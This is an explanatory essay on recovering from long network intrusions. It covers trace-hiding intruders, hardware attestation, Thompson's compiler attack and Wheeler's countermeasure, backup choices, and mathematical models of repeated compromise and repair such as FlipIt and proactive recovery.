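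Some intruders also remove their traces, so a search of the disk a week later might find every file in its proper place. CISA's *SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), a guide to detecting the SolarWinds intruder, describes how they replaced a legitimate program with their own, ran it and then restored the original. They did the same with scheduled jobs, and often deleted their tools once they had remote access.

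Logs kept on another machine are harder for an intruder to alter or erase. NIST recommends constantly copying log data to a small number of log servers. An intruder who takes over the surveyors' file server can erase its log, but would also have to break into the log server to erase the copy. The intruder can still stop or falsify the log data the file server sends from then on, so responders should treat an unexplained gap as a warning.

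Comparing two sets of records can also expose a forged login. When one of the surveyors signs in to a cloud service through the firm's own sign-on server, both the server and the cloud service record the login. If an intruder forges the sign-on statement, only the cloud service has a record. CISA therefore tells defenders to look for cloud logins with no matching local record.

All of this depends on surviving records, and long intrusions often last longer than the records are kept. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), in its edition of the five-nation advice on uncovering intruders, advises collecting logs and other evidence before trying to limit the damage. Responders can then search the copies again if someone publishes new signs of the same intruder, which is how Volexity eventually explained the think tank's third breach.

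### Hardware-based checks

A program that looks for altered software is least reliable when it runs on the device it is checking. Ivanti makes gateways that staff use to connect to their employer's network, and its Integrity Checker Tool looks for files that differ from the expected versions. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, a joint advisory of February 2024, reports that investigators found web shells on gateways where the tool had found no mismatches. CISA warns that a clean result can create "a false sense of security". In a laboratory, CISA's researchers also kept full control of a gateway after factory resets and upgrades.

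Ivanti replied that the laboratory technique does not work in live environments and that it had seen no intruder successfully persist this way. It also released an updated tool that lets customers examine a snapshot of all the files. CISA had tested a virtual gateway on a closed network, so Ivanti may be right about the technique. But that would not explain the web shells that the earlier tool missed on customers' gateways.

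CISA adds that if a device's software can modify the tool that checks it, the only way to establish trust is to return the device to the manufacturer. Hardware-based attestation is meant to avoid this problem. It uses a separate chip that the main software cannot rewrite, such as the Trusted Platform Module found in many business computers. The check has five steps:

1. When the computer starts, a small piece of protected code calculates a fingerprint of the next program and sends it to the chip before running that program. The fingerprint, or hash, changes if anyone changes the program.
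2. Each program does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system.
3. The chip holds a value R. For every new fingerprint m, it replaces R with H(R, m), where H is the hash function. Software can add fingerprints but cannot set R to a value of its choice, and R starts afresh only when the computer restarts.
4. A second computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs R and the random number together with a key that never leaves the chip.
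5. The second computer checks the signature and compares R with the value that unaltered software would produce.

The random number prevents an intruder from reusing a signature from before the break-in. If the intruder has altered the start-up code, R comes out wrong, and a program that runs later cannot correct it.

Attestation is strong evidence about firmware and start-up code, where ordinary searches are least effective, but weak evidence about anything the chip does not measure. Logging in with a stolen password leaves R unchanged, and exploiting a flaw in a running program may do the same. The method also relies on the chip and the first piece of code being sound, and on somebody updating the expected value after every legitimate change.

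### Decoys and failed attempts

A decoy is something that nobody in the firm has a reason to use, such as an account without an owner. NIST recommends checking such "deception technology" during an investigation. The surveyors could put a false password in the text file where the technician once kept a real one. Only an intruder or the occasional curious employee would try it, so a single attempt would justify reopening the case. If nobody tries it, the surveyors learn much less, because an intruder who still has an administrator account does not need to look for passwords.

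Failed attempts to return are more informative. CISA tells agencies to monitor for failed logins after they change the passwords on network devices. Many failures will come from forgotten scheduled jobs that still use an old password. But if someone abroad tries the deleted backup account, the surveyors know that the intruder still wants to get in and that this route is closed. The attempt is also weak evidence that the intruder has no other route, because an intruder with a working foothold has less reason to try an old one, though some may be testing their spare routes.

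### Why silence is weak evidence

One BRICKSTORM sample that Mandiant recovered was set to wait until a fixed date months ahead before trying to contact its command server. The intruder had installed it after the victim began investigating, on a server that manages virtual machines. Responders who watched that server's traffic for a few weeks would have seen none from this program, however good their equipment was.

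A quiet period is stronger evidence that the intruder is gone if an intruder who still had a foothold would probably have done something visible by then. In a group of 100 networks, 40 might still contain a foothold after a clean-up. If the intruders are patient spies, perhaps only 4 of the 40 do anything visible in two months. Of the 96 quiet networks, 36 still have a foothold, so the risk for a quiet network has fallen only from 40 per cent to 37.5. If the intruders are extortionists in a hurry, perhaps 36 of the 40 reveal themselves in that time. Only 4 of the 64 quiet networks then have a foothold, or about 6 per cent.

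### Three illustrative calculations

The same reasoning applies to searches. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose an intruder has 20 footholds and the responders find each one independently with a probability of 0.95. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, they would have to find each foothold with a probability of about 0.997, which would be hard for any team. It is easier to reduce the number of footholds they need to find. If 15 of the 20 are stolen passwords and the firm replaces every password, only five are left to find, and the chance of finding them all rises to 77 per cent.

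Now suppose that after a clean-up there is a 40 per cent chance that a foothold remains. The responders make three independent searches, each of which would catch a remaining foothold 70 per cent of the time, and all three find nothing. A foothold escapes all three with a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. If a network without footholds always produces a clean search, the chance that one remains is

0.4 × 0.027 / (0.4 × 0.027 + 0.6) ≈ 1.8 per cent.

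Real searches are rarely independent. Suppose that 20 per cent of footholds are where none of the searches can find them, and that each search finds 70 per cent of the rest. The probability that all three searches miss a remaining foothold is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 0.22, and the same formula gives about 13 per cent.

| Clean searches | Chance a foothold remains, independent searches | Chance a foothold remains, shared blind spot |
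|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | Never below 11.8% |

A fourth search of the same kind would lower the risk only from 12.9 to 12.1 per cent. A new method that catches half of all footholds, but does not share the blind spot, would lower it to about 7 per cent. Responders should therefore prefer a different kind of search, even a mediocre one, to repeating a good one. The load balancers in the Velvet Ant case were in a blind spot like this.

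### Thompson's corrupted compiler

Searches that rely on the same tool can miss the same things. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how serious this problem can be.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. A compiler is also a program, and programmers usually make a new version by running the old one on the new source code. Thompson used this to hide a way into the Unix operating system:

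1. He altered the source code of the compiler so that it recognised Unix's login program and added a secret password while translating it.
2. He added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the translation.
3. He compiled the altered source once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both pieces from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean. But any new compiler built with the installed one contains both pieces of malicious code, and every login program it produces accepts the secret password. The compiler can copy this code into new compilers because a program can contain enough information to reproduce itself. Thompson opens with a short example of such a program.

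In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson concludes that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" makes untrusted code safe. He demonstrated his attack on a C compiler, but says he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, or even microcode, the instructions built into a processor. The lower the level, the harder the alteration is to find. Rebuilding a system from clean source code is therefore not enough if the intruder has reached the tools used to rebuild it.

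The main reply comes from David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which presents his 2009 dissertation and later developments. Wheeler developed an idea of Henry Spencer's for testing a suspect compiler, A, with the help of an unrelated compiler, T:

1. Take the source code of A's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced A, and compile it with T. Call the result B.
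2. Use B to compile A's source code. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B will differ from A's real parent because T produces different machine code. But B and the real parent come from the same source code, so they should translate any program in the same way, and C should be identical to A. If A contains something not in its source, C will lack it and the two will not match. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted.

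The proof assumes that T can compile the parent's source and that the parent always produces the same output from the same input. It also assumes that T, the computer running the test and the comparison program contain nothing that would affect this particular result. T can be slow, and even malicious in ways that don't affect the result. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. Wheeler leaves corrupted hardware largely to future research, because comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

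Wheeler's method still requires trust, but that trust is much easier to justify. Under Thompson's argument, a defender has to trust one compiler completely, whereas Wheeler's method only requires believing that two compilers do not contain the same hidden corruption. The defender can choose the second compiler after the attack, so the intruder would have to corrupt it without knowing which one it will be.

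The systems used for the comparison still need to be different enough from each other. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, rebuilt it on three Linux-based systems with three versions of GCC, and later with another compiler. The results were identical every time. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the systems had so many components in common that they could share a blind spot.

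Attackers do target programming tools. Wheeler notes that in 2015 a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming software put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, according to an estimate by the security company FireEye. Thompson's own corrupted compiler eventually failed because a mistake made it grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. People noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until they broke the part that copied itself. Thompson is not sure they ever understood what they had found.

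### When to close an incident

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) sets two conditions that investigators should meet before recovery starts in earnest. First, they should know roughly what the intruder wanted, or have an expert confirm that the aim is not apparent. Second, they should have high confidence that they understand how the intruder keeps access, or that the intruder does not mean to keep it. NIST accepts that an extortionist's deadline may force them to start before they meet these conditions. The conditions are also a sensible minimum for closing an incident, since a team that cannot explain how the intruder kept access has little reason to think the intruder has left.

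NIST is more relaxed about ending recovery. It says that complete recovery is often impractical, for example when a firm cannot tell which of its stored virtual machines the intruder compromised. The firm might set up a system that automatically identifies affected machines and then declare recovery over, "pending discovery of another active incident". Making closure provisional is reasonable, but the automatic system can miss a dormant program just as any other search can, so it should not be the only reason for closing.

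A more practical rule is to search again only if the chance of finding a foothold, multiplied by the loss that finding it would prevent, exceeds the cost of the search. Suppose the surveyors have made the three searches with a shared blind spot, the intruder's return would cost them $2 million, and another search would cost $50,000.

| Next search | Chance that it finds a foothold | Expected saving |
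|---|---|---|
| Same method again | 0.9% | $18,000 |
| New method that catches half of all footholds | 6.4% | $129,000 |

The surveyors should pay for the new search instead of repeating the old one. They can reasonably close the incident when no available method is worth its price, provided that they keep their logs, continue monitoring and name someone with the authority to reopen the case. A ministry with more to lose should therefore search for longer than a surveying firm.

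### Eradication as a probability

Goldstein speaks of reducing a likelihood, which already treats eradication as a matter of degree. Directors who are told that an intruder has been eradicated may cancel the monitoring. A stated probability, such as a 13 per cent chance that a foothold remains, gives them a reason to keep it and lets them compare the risk with the cost of reducing it.

The objection is that nobody knows the inputs. The 40 per cent, the 70 per cent and the size of the blind spot were all invented, and a contractor who wants to look successful could choose figures that give a comforting answer. A firm can estimate some of the inputs by planting harmless imitation footholds and counting how many the searchers find. It can also have two teams search separately. If one team finds 12 footholds, the other finds 10 and 8 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 ×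 10 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is probably missing. This estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same kinds of places, and the people who plant imitation footholds may overlook those places too.

A single precise figure would therefore overstate the responders' certainty. A range is more honest, especially if they also state the boundary and what they did not search. The surveyors' contractors might write that they have replaced every password in the directory and rebuilt every machine the intruder is known to have controlled. They might add that two independent searches of the other computers found nothing, but that neither covered staff phones or the supplier's maintenance account. They might then put the chance of a remaining foothold at between 5 and 15 per cent. Even if the directors disputed the range, they would know that the phones had not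 been searched and could ask about them.

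## Recovery of service and recovery of trust

On the Monday after the eviction, the surveyors' staff can open their drawings, send email and submit a tender. The directors might reasonably say the firm has recovered, but recovery can mean three things. Recovery of service means the systems work again. Recovery of trust means their owner has reason to believe that nobody else controls them. Recovery of safety means the intruder no longer threatens the systems.

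Systems can provide service even when they can't be trusted. When the administrator noticed the strange login on 3 July, every system in the firm was working, but the intruder controlled the directory.

An organisation can also regain trust in its systems without being safe from the intruder. If the surveyors replace every computer, build a new directory and change every password, they have excellent reason to trust their systems. But the intruder still has their own machines, knows the firm well and has whatever motive they had in March, so they could send another false email on Tuesday.

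Safety doesn't guarantee trust either. If the police had arrested the intruder in July, that person would no longer have been a threat, but the program on the clerk's laptop would have kept running, and anyone who had bought the access could have used it.

### What NIST's recovery guide covers

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (SP 800-184) defines recovery as "full restoration, in a timely manner, of any capabilities or services" that an incident has impaired, wording it takes from a 2015 US government strategy. This definition describes recovery of service. NIST adds that recovery is usually a matter of degree, with different systems at different stages.

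The guide's two fictional scenarios, a theft of customer data and a ransomware attack, set a higher standard for recovering trust. In the data theft, the team ends active recovery when it has restored the data to a known-good state, fixed the weaknesses and determined that the adversary is gone, which monitoring during the restoration helps to confirm. The organisation keeps monitoring afterwards to make sure it has "exclusive control of the operational environment".

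Most of NIST's suggested measures of recovery quality concern service, such as the share of systems that meet their uptime targets and the share of restorations from backup that succeed. In the data theft scenario, the team also tracks the share of users who are back online. The surveyors could score well on all of these measures with the false backup account still in place. NIST does warn that misused measurements can lead to "a false sense of recovery".

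NIST tells organisations to stay prepared for a recurrence and does not promise safety. It could hardly promise it, since a recovery team can have exclusive control only of the organisation's own systems and cannot control what an intruder does elsewhere.

NIST's catalogue still lists only the December 2016 edition of the guide, even though NIST has since replaced its main incident response guidance. Its newer work on recovery is narrower. *Ransomware Risk Management* (Souppaya, Barker and colleagues, 2026) updated NIST's ransomware advice in June, and NIST (2026) released a draft in May on response and recovery in industrial control systems.

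### Choosing a restore point

A restore point is a past moment to which a backup can return a system. To restore a known-good state, responders need a restore point from before the intrusion. If the intruder entered D days ago and the oldest backup is B days old, a clean copy exists only if B is greater than D.

Responders rarely know D exactly. In NIST's data theft scenario, the team works out the last known-good state from the investigators' timeline, which may be wrong. Choosing too early a date loses some work, but choosing too late a date reinstalls the intruder's programs, so going back somewhat further than the evidence requires is sensible.

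Clean copies also become fewer while responders investigate. Suppose the surveyors keep daily backups for 130 days. On 3 July their oldest copy dates from 23 February, eight days before the clerk answered the false email, so they have eight clean copies. The backup system deletes the oldest copy every night, and by 11 July all eight are gone. A team that followed Aldridge's advice to prepare quietly for four to eight weeks would lose every clean copy unless it first saved the old backups somewhere else. Saving them costs little, and responders should do it on the first day, before they know when the intrusion began.

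Long dwell times can leave victims without a clean backup. The median dwell time for espionage in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 122 days, so at least half of those victims would have had no clean copy if they had kept backups for 90 days. Extortion victims can face the same problem. Darktrace's *When reality diverges from the playbook* describes a healthcare organisation where attackers probably entered in mid-October 2025 and began encrypting data in January 2026. With 90 days of backups, the oldest copy would date from around the time of the break-in, so it would be hard to tell whether it was clean.

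### When every backup is too recent

Suppose an accountancy firm discovers an intruder who entered its network 200 days ago, and the firm's oldest backup is 90 days old. The intruder had already been inside for 110 days when the firm made that backup, so no backup of the whole network is known to be good.

The firm can still recover by treating data and programs differently. It has to restore its clients' ledgers from the backups because they exist nowhere else. Its programs are also used by thousands of other firms, so it can get fresh copies from the manufacturers instead of reusing the old ones.

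| What the firm needs | Where it comes from | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and programs | Manufacturers' current versions | The manufacturer's digital signature |
| Ledgers and documents | The latest intact backup | Bank statements and clients' own records |
| User accounts and permissions | The personnel department's staff list | A named person for every account |
| Settings and scheduled jobs | The firm's written configuration | Review of each line by a second person |

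The latest backup is usually the best source for the ledgers. Using the oldest one would lose the firm three months of work, and even that copy was made after the break-in. An older copy is better only if the firm knows the intruder changed the data, for instance by replacing a supplier's bank details. The firm can look for such changes by comparing copies from different dates with records held outside the firm.

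The line between data and programs isn't always clear. A spreadsheet can contain a small program that runs when somebody opens it, and a list of user accounts is data that decides who can log in. The firm should treat anything that can run or grant access as a program, even if it sits in a folder of documents.

Restore points can also differ between machines. Suppose the logs show that the intruder first reached the ledger server 60 days ago. Copies of that server between 61 and 90 days old may be clean, even though no copy of the first infected laptop is. Restoring the server from one of those copies would save some work, but it would rely on logs that the intruder may have altered. Rebuilding is safer because it works regardless of when the intrusion began.

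### Rebuilding away from the old network

If the accountants rebuilt their ledger server and plugged it straight back into the old network, the intruder could attack it from the next infected machine. NIST therefore suggests including a separate recovery network in the plan, along with a staging system, a computer on which staff check restored data before anyone uses it. The recovery could go as follows:

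1. Set up the recovery network without any connection to the old one.
2. Build a new directory there and give staff new passwords, which they enter only on clean machines.
3. Copy data from the backups to the staging system and check it.
4. Restore the other systems in order of dependence, so that nothing comes online before the systems it relies on.
5. Check each system before connecting it to anything outside the recovery network.

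The directory comes early in recovery because other systems rely on it to decide who may log in. NIST warns that an adversary who keeps an account that can manage the directory will still have access after recovery, as the surveyors' intruder would with the false backup account.

Some dependencies are easy to overlook. NIST mentions a person who takes a result from one system and posts it to a colleague, who types it into another. No inventory tool would find that connection, so the team has to ask people how they work.

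For the final check, NIST's team brings in the incident responders and outside experts to confirm that rebuilt servers no longer have the original weaknesses. Security staff then approve each system, and its users test it. The users' test shows that the service works again, but it gives very little evidence that the system can be trusted. Accountants, for example, would see the same ledger whether or not an intruder could also read it.

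### A compromise that outlived its recovery

At-Bay's *The Breach That Never Closed* describes a commercial property company that considered a ransomware incident closed once work resumed. The contractor that ran the company's computers had restored them from backups, but nobody had investigated how the attackers got in, what they had touched or whether they had left.

About two years later, a security alert suggested that someone might be copying data out of the network. At-Bay, which sells cyber insurance and security services, was preparing to restore the company's directory when its engineers found encrypted files that did not match the new attack and dated from the first one. Without the company's knowledge, the original attackers still had access and had listed it on a leak site, where extortionists name their victims and publish stolen data.

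Even the recovery of service was incomplete. Important directory files stayed encrypted for two years, which prevented full recovery of the domain, and nobody noticed because the staff could still do their jobs.

At-Bay cut the network off from the internet, helped the contractor set up a separate clean network, and rebuilt the directory and every server and workstation from scratch. The company recovered all its data without paying a ransom. At-Bay took four days to identify the entry point, the theft and the method used to keep access.

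At-Bay doesn't describe that surviving access or say outright that the new attack came through it. If the attack did come through it, this was re-emergence. At-Bay also sells the monitoring it recommends, and its statement that the breach is now "closed for good" is no easier to verify than the contractor's belief two years earlier. The case is still good evidence that a company can work normally for years on systems it has no reason to trust.

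### Attacks on the means of recovery

Recovery depends on backups that the intruder has not reached, and attackers have good reason to target them. On 9 October, Arghire (2026), in *Unpatched AhsayCBS Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported that attackers were exploiting two unpatched flaws in AhsayCBS, software for running a backup server. The flaws let them bypass the login and run commands on the server. Ahsay's first patch failed, according to eSecurity Planet's *Ahsay Confirms Failed Patch for Two Exploited Backup Flaws* (2026), and the company had to issue an emergency fix.

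The first attackers seen by the security company Huntress worked hurriedly, planting web shells and programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victim's computers. Huntress' *Inside an AhsayCBS Intrusion* then described a larger operation on exploited backup servers. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit AhsayCBS Flaws to Deploy Sandbox-Evading Python Backdoor* (2026) explains that this intruder hid web shells in several places, brought in ordinary remote-access software and installed a custom program for receiving commands. Patching the original flaws would not remove any of these.

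On a related backup server from another manufacturer, Huntress saw a command that appeared to collect stored passwords. Backup software needs powerful credentials because it has to read everything it copies, so an intruder who takes them may be able to enter the systems the backups are meant to restore. The miners suggest that the intruder wanted money, and stealing passwords does not itself alter the backups, but anyone with that much control of the server might also be able to delete or change them.

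The custom program was built to run only on the machine where the intruder had installed it, which weakens the staging check. If responders restored a copy of the infected server to a different computer and watched it for a week, the program might do nothing, and they could wrongly conclude that the backup was clean.

Attackers also attacked backup products other than AhsayCBS. In December, Arghire (2026) reported in *Another Acronis Backup Plugin Zero-Day Exploited in Attacks* that attackers had exploited a flaw in an Acronis backup plugin before a patch was available. Arctic Wolf's *From CitrixBleed 2 to Cloudflared* found that attackers using the Anubis ransomware in 2026 targeted network storage and systems close to the backups, which made recovery harder.

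Fresh copies of software from its manufacturer can also be unsafe. Martin and Greig (2026), in *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates*, report that attackers repeatedly altered the update servers of AOMEI's Windows backup tool between April and July, each time redirecting the software to malware for only a few minutes. They did so at least twice more after a security company first warned AOMEI. A victim recovering from one intrusion could have let in another intruder by updating its backup tool while the servers were altered.

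NIST's ransomware team checks every backup before relying on it, and its long-term plan includes extra copies kept offline and in different places. An intruder on the network cannot change an offline copy, but the copy may already contain the intruder's programs if it was made after the break-in.

### What recovery cannot undo

Restoring from a backup replaces deleted data but does not retrieve the copies an intruder has taken. The intruder will still have the surveyors' old tender documents however well the firm rebuilds its network.

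A victim's options depend on whether the stolen information can be changed. The surveyors can make a stolen password useless by changing it, and they can revise their prices before the next tender, which makes the old documents less valuable. But they can't change their employees' dates of birth or medical histories. In NIST's data theft scenario, the organisation notifies the affected customers and arranges credit monitoring for them. This helps limit the harm, although the thief still has the data.

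NIST accepts that an attack may be so severe that the victim cannot recover and fails financially, and suggests that organisations work out in advance where that "point of no return" lies.

### Working on systems presumed compromised

If responders can never be certain that an intruder is gone, an organisation may want systems that can do their most important work even with an intruder inside. NIST calls this cyber resiliency. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160 Volume 2), Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues (2021) define it as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" problems that include attacks and compromises. They want engineers to judge whether a system can meet its organisation's needs where advanced persistent threats are present.

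When Ross and colleagues announced the 2021 draft, they started from the premise that adversaries sometimes get in despite the best protective measures. Some services, such as hospital care and water supply, also cannot stop while responders look for the intruder. NIST therefore wants systems that carry out essential functions "even in a degraded or debilitated state".

The surveyors could apply this idea at little expense. They could require a telephone call to a known number before any large payment, so that an intruder could not steal money just by controlling the email system. They could keep the most valuable tenders on a computer with its own passwords, and rebuild exposed servers every month whether or not anyone suspected a problem. These measures would limit the damage from an undetected intruder. Researchers have used mathematical models to study how often such repairs are needed.

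One objection to resilience is that it gives managers an excuse to leave an intruder in place. Eviction is expensive and unpopular, and a director who hears that the firm can operate while compromised may ask why it should spend $600,000 on a weekend without email. NIST's recovery guide could support the same excuse, since it lets a team declare recovery over before finding every affected machine.

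The objection is most serious in espionage cases. A spy wants the victim's systems to work, because a firm that has stopped writing bids has no new ones to steal. The surveyors could carry out every essential function for years while the intruder read each bid before the client did. This would count as a success if resilience meant only protecting the service.

Withstanding an attack may also only delay it. In the healthcare case, Darktrace says its automatic blocking at first held the attackers back and gave the organisation time to act, but the attack continued when the blocks expired.

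Presuming compromise is still a sensible precaution against undiscovered footholds, but on its own it is a poor reason to keep a known one. Ross and colleagues include recovery in their definition, so an organisation that merely tolerates an intruder has met only part of it. If the surveyors' directors decide to leave a known foothold alone, they should record who made the decision and when they will review it.

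## Mathematical models of repeated compromise and repair

If the surveyors rebuild their exposed servers on the first of every month, an intruder who breaks in on the second keeps access for about four weeks, while one who breaks in on the thirtieth keeps it for a day or so. Whether a monthly rebuild is enough depends on how often intruders get back in, how quickly they do damage and what each rebuild costs. Three families of mathematical models address these questions. All three treat break-ins as recurring events, so they describe how much an intruder can hold in the long run but do not predict when the intruder will be gone.

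### FlipIt

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can take the resource at any moment by making a move, which has a cost. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player can find out who holds the resource only by making a move. If they already held it, the move was wasted. A player's score is the share of the time they hold the resource, minus the cost of their moves averaged over time.

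When the game represents a persistent intruder, an attacker's move is a whole campaign that ends in control of the network. A defender's move is a full clean-up, in which staff patch every machine, change every password and reinstall the critical servers. This is close to the eviction CISA describes.

In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals, and each starts at a random time that the other doesn't know. Suppose the intruder moves a times a day and the defender b times a day, where b is larger.

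1. The gap between two of the defender's moves is 1/b days.
2. The intruder moves at most once in any gap, and does so with probability a/b.
3. The break-in is equally likely to come at any point in the gap, so on average the intruder holds the resource for half of it.
4. The intruder's long-run share of the time is therefore a/b × 1/2, or a/(2b).

If the intruder is the faster player, the same reasoning gives the defender a share of b/(2a).

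| Defender resets every | Intruder returns every | Intruder's share | Defender's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40 days | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 50% | 50% |
| 10 days | 2 days | 90% | 10% |

If the defender in the last row resets twice as often, every five days, they still control the network only 20 per cent of the time.

Whether the intruder keeps playing depends on the costs. Van Dijk and colleagues measure them in time, so a break-in might cost the intruder the equivalent of 20 days of control. If the defender resets every 30 days, each break-in gives the intruder only 15 days of control on average, so the intruder does best to give up. In general, an intruder who doesn't know the defender's timing should give up if the gap between resets is less than twice the cost of a break-in.

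This is the game's most encouraging result, but it requires cheap resets and expensive break-ins. Van Dijk and colleagues see promise in virtual machines, which are software-based computers that staff can replace from a clean copy in minutes. The surveyors could do that every week, but they could not repeat a $650,000 full eviction every month. Their intruder also got in with one false email. If another email costs the intruder only as much as a day of control is worth, the surveyors would have to reset everything more than once every two days.

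#### An intruder who learns the timetable

A fixed timetable works badly if the intruder can discover it. Someone with a stolen password can find out when the firm changes it by trying to log in, but the firm does not learn from the change whether the old password had been stolen. An intruder who knows the timetable can break in immediately after each reset. To make this unprofitable, the defender has to reset before the intruder has had control for long enough to recoup the cost of one break-in, which lowers the limit on the reset interval in the example above from 40 days to 20.

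The defender can also reset at random times. Van Dijk and colleagues analyse resets that are equally likely at every moment, however long ago the last one was. The intruder therefore cannot use the time of the last reset to predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that no strategy is better for the intruder than breaking in at regular intervals. If r is the average number of resets between two break-ins, the intruder's share of the time is (1 − e^(−r))/r. In the table below, both sides move once every ten days on average, so r is 1.

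| Defender's timing | What the intruder knows | Intruder's share |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days exactly | Not the timetable | 50% |
| Every 10 days exactly | The timetable | Almost 100% |
| Random, every 10 days on average | The time of the last reset | 63% |

Random timing is worse for the defender than a fixed timetable that stays secret, because some gaps between resets are long. But it limits the loss if secrecy fails. In simulations, van Dijk and colleagues improved on random timing by adding a fixed wait after each reset before the random wait began. This raised the defender's score by 15 to 140 per cent, depending on the costs.

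#### Resets that fail

The biggest weakness of the basic game as a model of practice is its assumption that every reset works. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest a variant in which moves sometimes fail. Suppose the defender resets every 10 days, the intruder returns every 40, and each reset has an independent 50 per cent chance of removing the intruder. The intruder's share then rises from 12.5 per cent to about 35 per cent.

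The defender is better off when resets fail independently of one another. If every reset misses the same foothold, as both clean-ups missed the load balancers Velvet Ant was using, the intruder keeps control however often the defender resets.

The basic game also has only one resource, which one player holds completely. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several resources because real systems usually have more than one. In *QFlip* (2019), the defender or attacker can learn the opponent's timing from experience, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders. These versions are more realistic, but they still depend on costs and rates of attack that a defender can usually only guess.

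The share of time an intruder controls a network also reflects some harms better than others, and it reflects theft poorly. An intruder who controls the surveyors' network for 12.5 per cent of a year has about 46 days to copy the tender documents, which takes an hour. The surveyors could lose every valuable document even though they control the network for the other 319 days.

### Secrets and services spread over several machines

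One way to protect a secret from a brief break-in is to ensure that no single machine contains it. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) shows how to do this against an adversary who moves from machine to machine. Earlier theory assumed that the adversary would take over at most a fixed fraction of the machines during the system's lifetime. Ostrovsky and Yung limit only the fraction controlled at any one time, so their "mobile adversary" can leave some machines and take others, and may eventually have controlled every machine in the network.

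While the adversary controls a machine, they can read its entire memory and make it do anything. When they leave, the machine restarts from read-only memory, which they cannot alter.

The defence uses secret sharing, which divides a number into pieces so that a few pieces alone reveal nothing about it. For example, three machines can store the number 7 so that any two of them can recover it.

1. Someone chooses a straight line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 3x. Machine 1 gets the value at x = 1, which is 10. Machine 2 gets 13 and machine 3 gets 16. Two points determine a line, so any two machines can work out where it starts. One point fits a line from any starting number.
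2. After a fixed period, the machines jointly create a random line that starts at zero, such as 5x, and each adds its value to its own share. The shares become 15, 23 and 31. They now lie on the line 7 + 8x, so the secret is still 7.
3. Each machine erases its old share.

Suppose the intruder steals the 10 from machine 1 before the change and the 23 from machine 2 after it. The line through those two points starts at −3, which is not the secret. To learn the secret, the intruder would have to control two machines in the same period.

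Practical schemes use remainders after division by a large prime number, because ordinary whole numbers can reveal a little about the secret. They also replace the line with a more complicated curve if recovering the secret should take more than two machines. Ostrovsky and Yung's full scheme divides each share again among all the machines, which lets the honest ones detect false shares and restore a restarted machine's data.

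The erasure in step 3 is essential because an intruder who finds the old 13 on machine 2 can combine it with the stolen 10 and get 7. A backup system that keeps copies of old shares would defeat the scheme, although keeping old backups is usually good advice after an intrusion.

Ostrovsky and Yung also assume that defenders detect and restart compromised machines at least as fast as the adversary takes them over. Otherwise the adversary eventually holds the whole network, which they call "a hopeless case". They thought the assumption reasonable because viruses usually became noticeable after a while. That was probably fair in 1991, but it fits espionage poorly. The BRICKSTORM sample that waited months before contacting its server, for example, was designed to go unnoticed.

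#### Recovery on a schedule

Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov removed the need to detect an intruder before repairing the system. Their paper *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* considers a service that runs on several replicas, which are computers that hold the same data and carry out the same requests. Some replicas may be "Byzantine", meaning that they may behave in any way, including sending false messages. Castro and Liskov's patent, *Byzantine fault tolerance*, describes recovering the replicas regularly, whether or not anyone has identified a failure or an attack. Each replica in turn restarts from a trusted copy of its software, gets new keys and checks its data against the other replicas.

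To tolerate f dishonest replicas, the service needs 3f + 1 in total, or four when f = 1. One of the four may never answer, so the service can't wait for more than three replies. The silent replica may be honest but slow, in which case one of the three replies may be false, but the two honest replies still outvote it. With only three replicas, the service could wait for just two replies, and if one were false, there would be no majority for the correct answer.

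The service stays correct, however many break-ins occur over its lifetime, as long as no more than f replicas are compromised within one window of vulnerability, which is roughly the time needed to recover all of them. Suppose each of four replicas restarts once a week and an intruder needs ten days to break into one. The first replica is clean again by the time the intruder has the second, so the intruder could take every replica several times a year without ever controlling two at once. If each break-in took two days, the intruder would hold two replicas before the week was over, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

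#### A flaw in every replica

The ten days in that example are for each replica. If all four run the same flawed software, an intruder who has worked out how to exploit the flaw on one can use the same method on the other three within minutes. Regular recovery does not help, because it reinstalls the flawed software from the trusted copy, and the intruder can break in again as soon as the replica restarts.

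The following figures are invented. Each week, the intruder has an independent 5 per cent chance of compromising each replica. The last column adds a 2 per cent chance each week that the intruder finds a flaw that all the replicas share.

| Replicas | Dishonest replicas tolerated | Weekly chance of too many, independent break-ins | Weekly chance of too many, with shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
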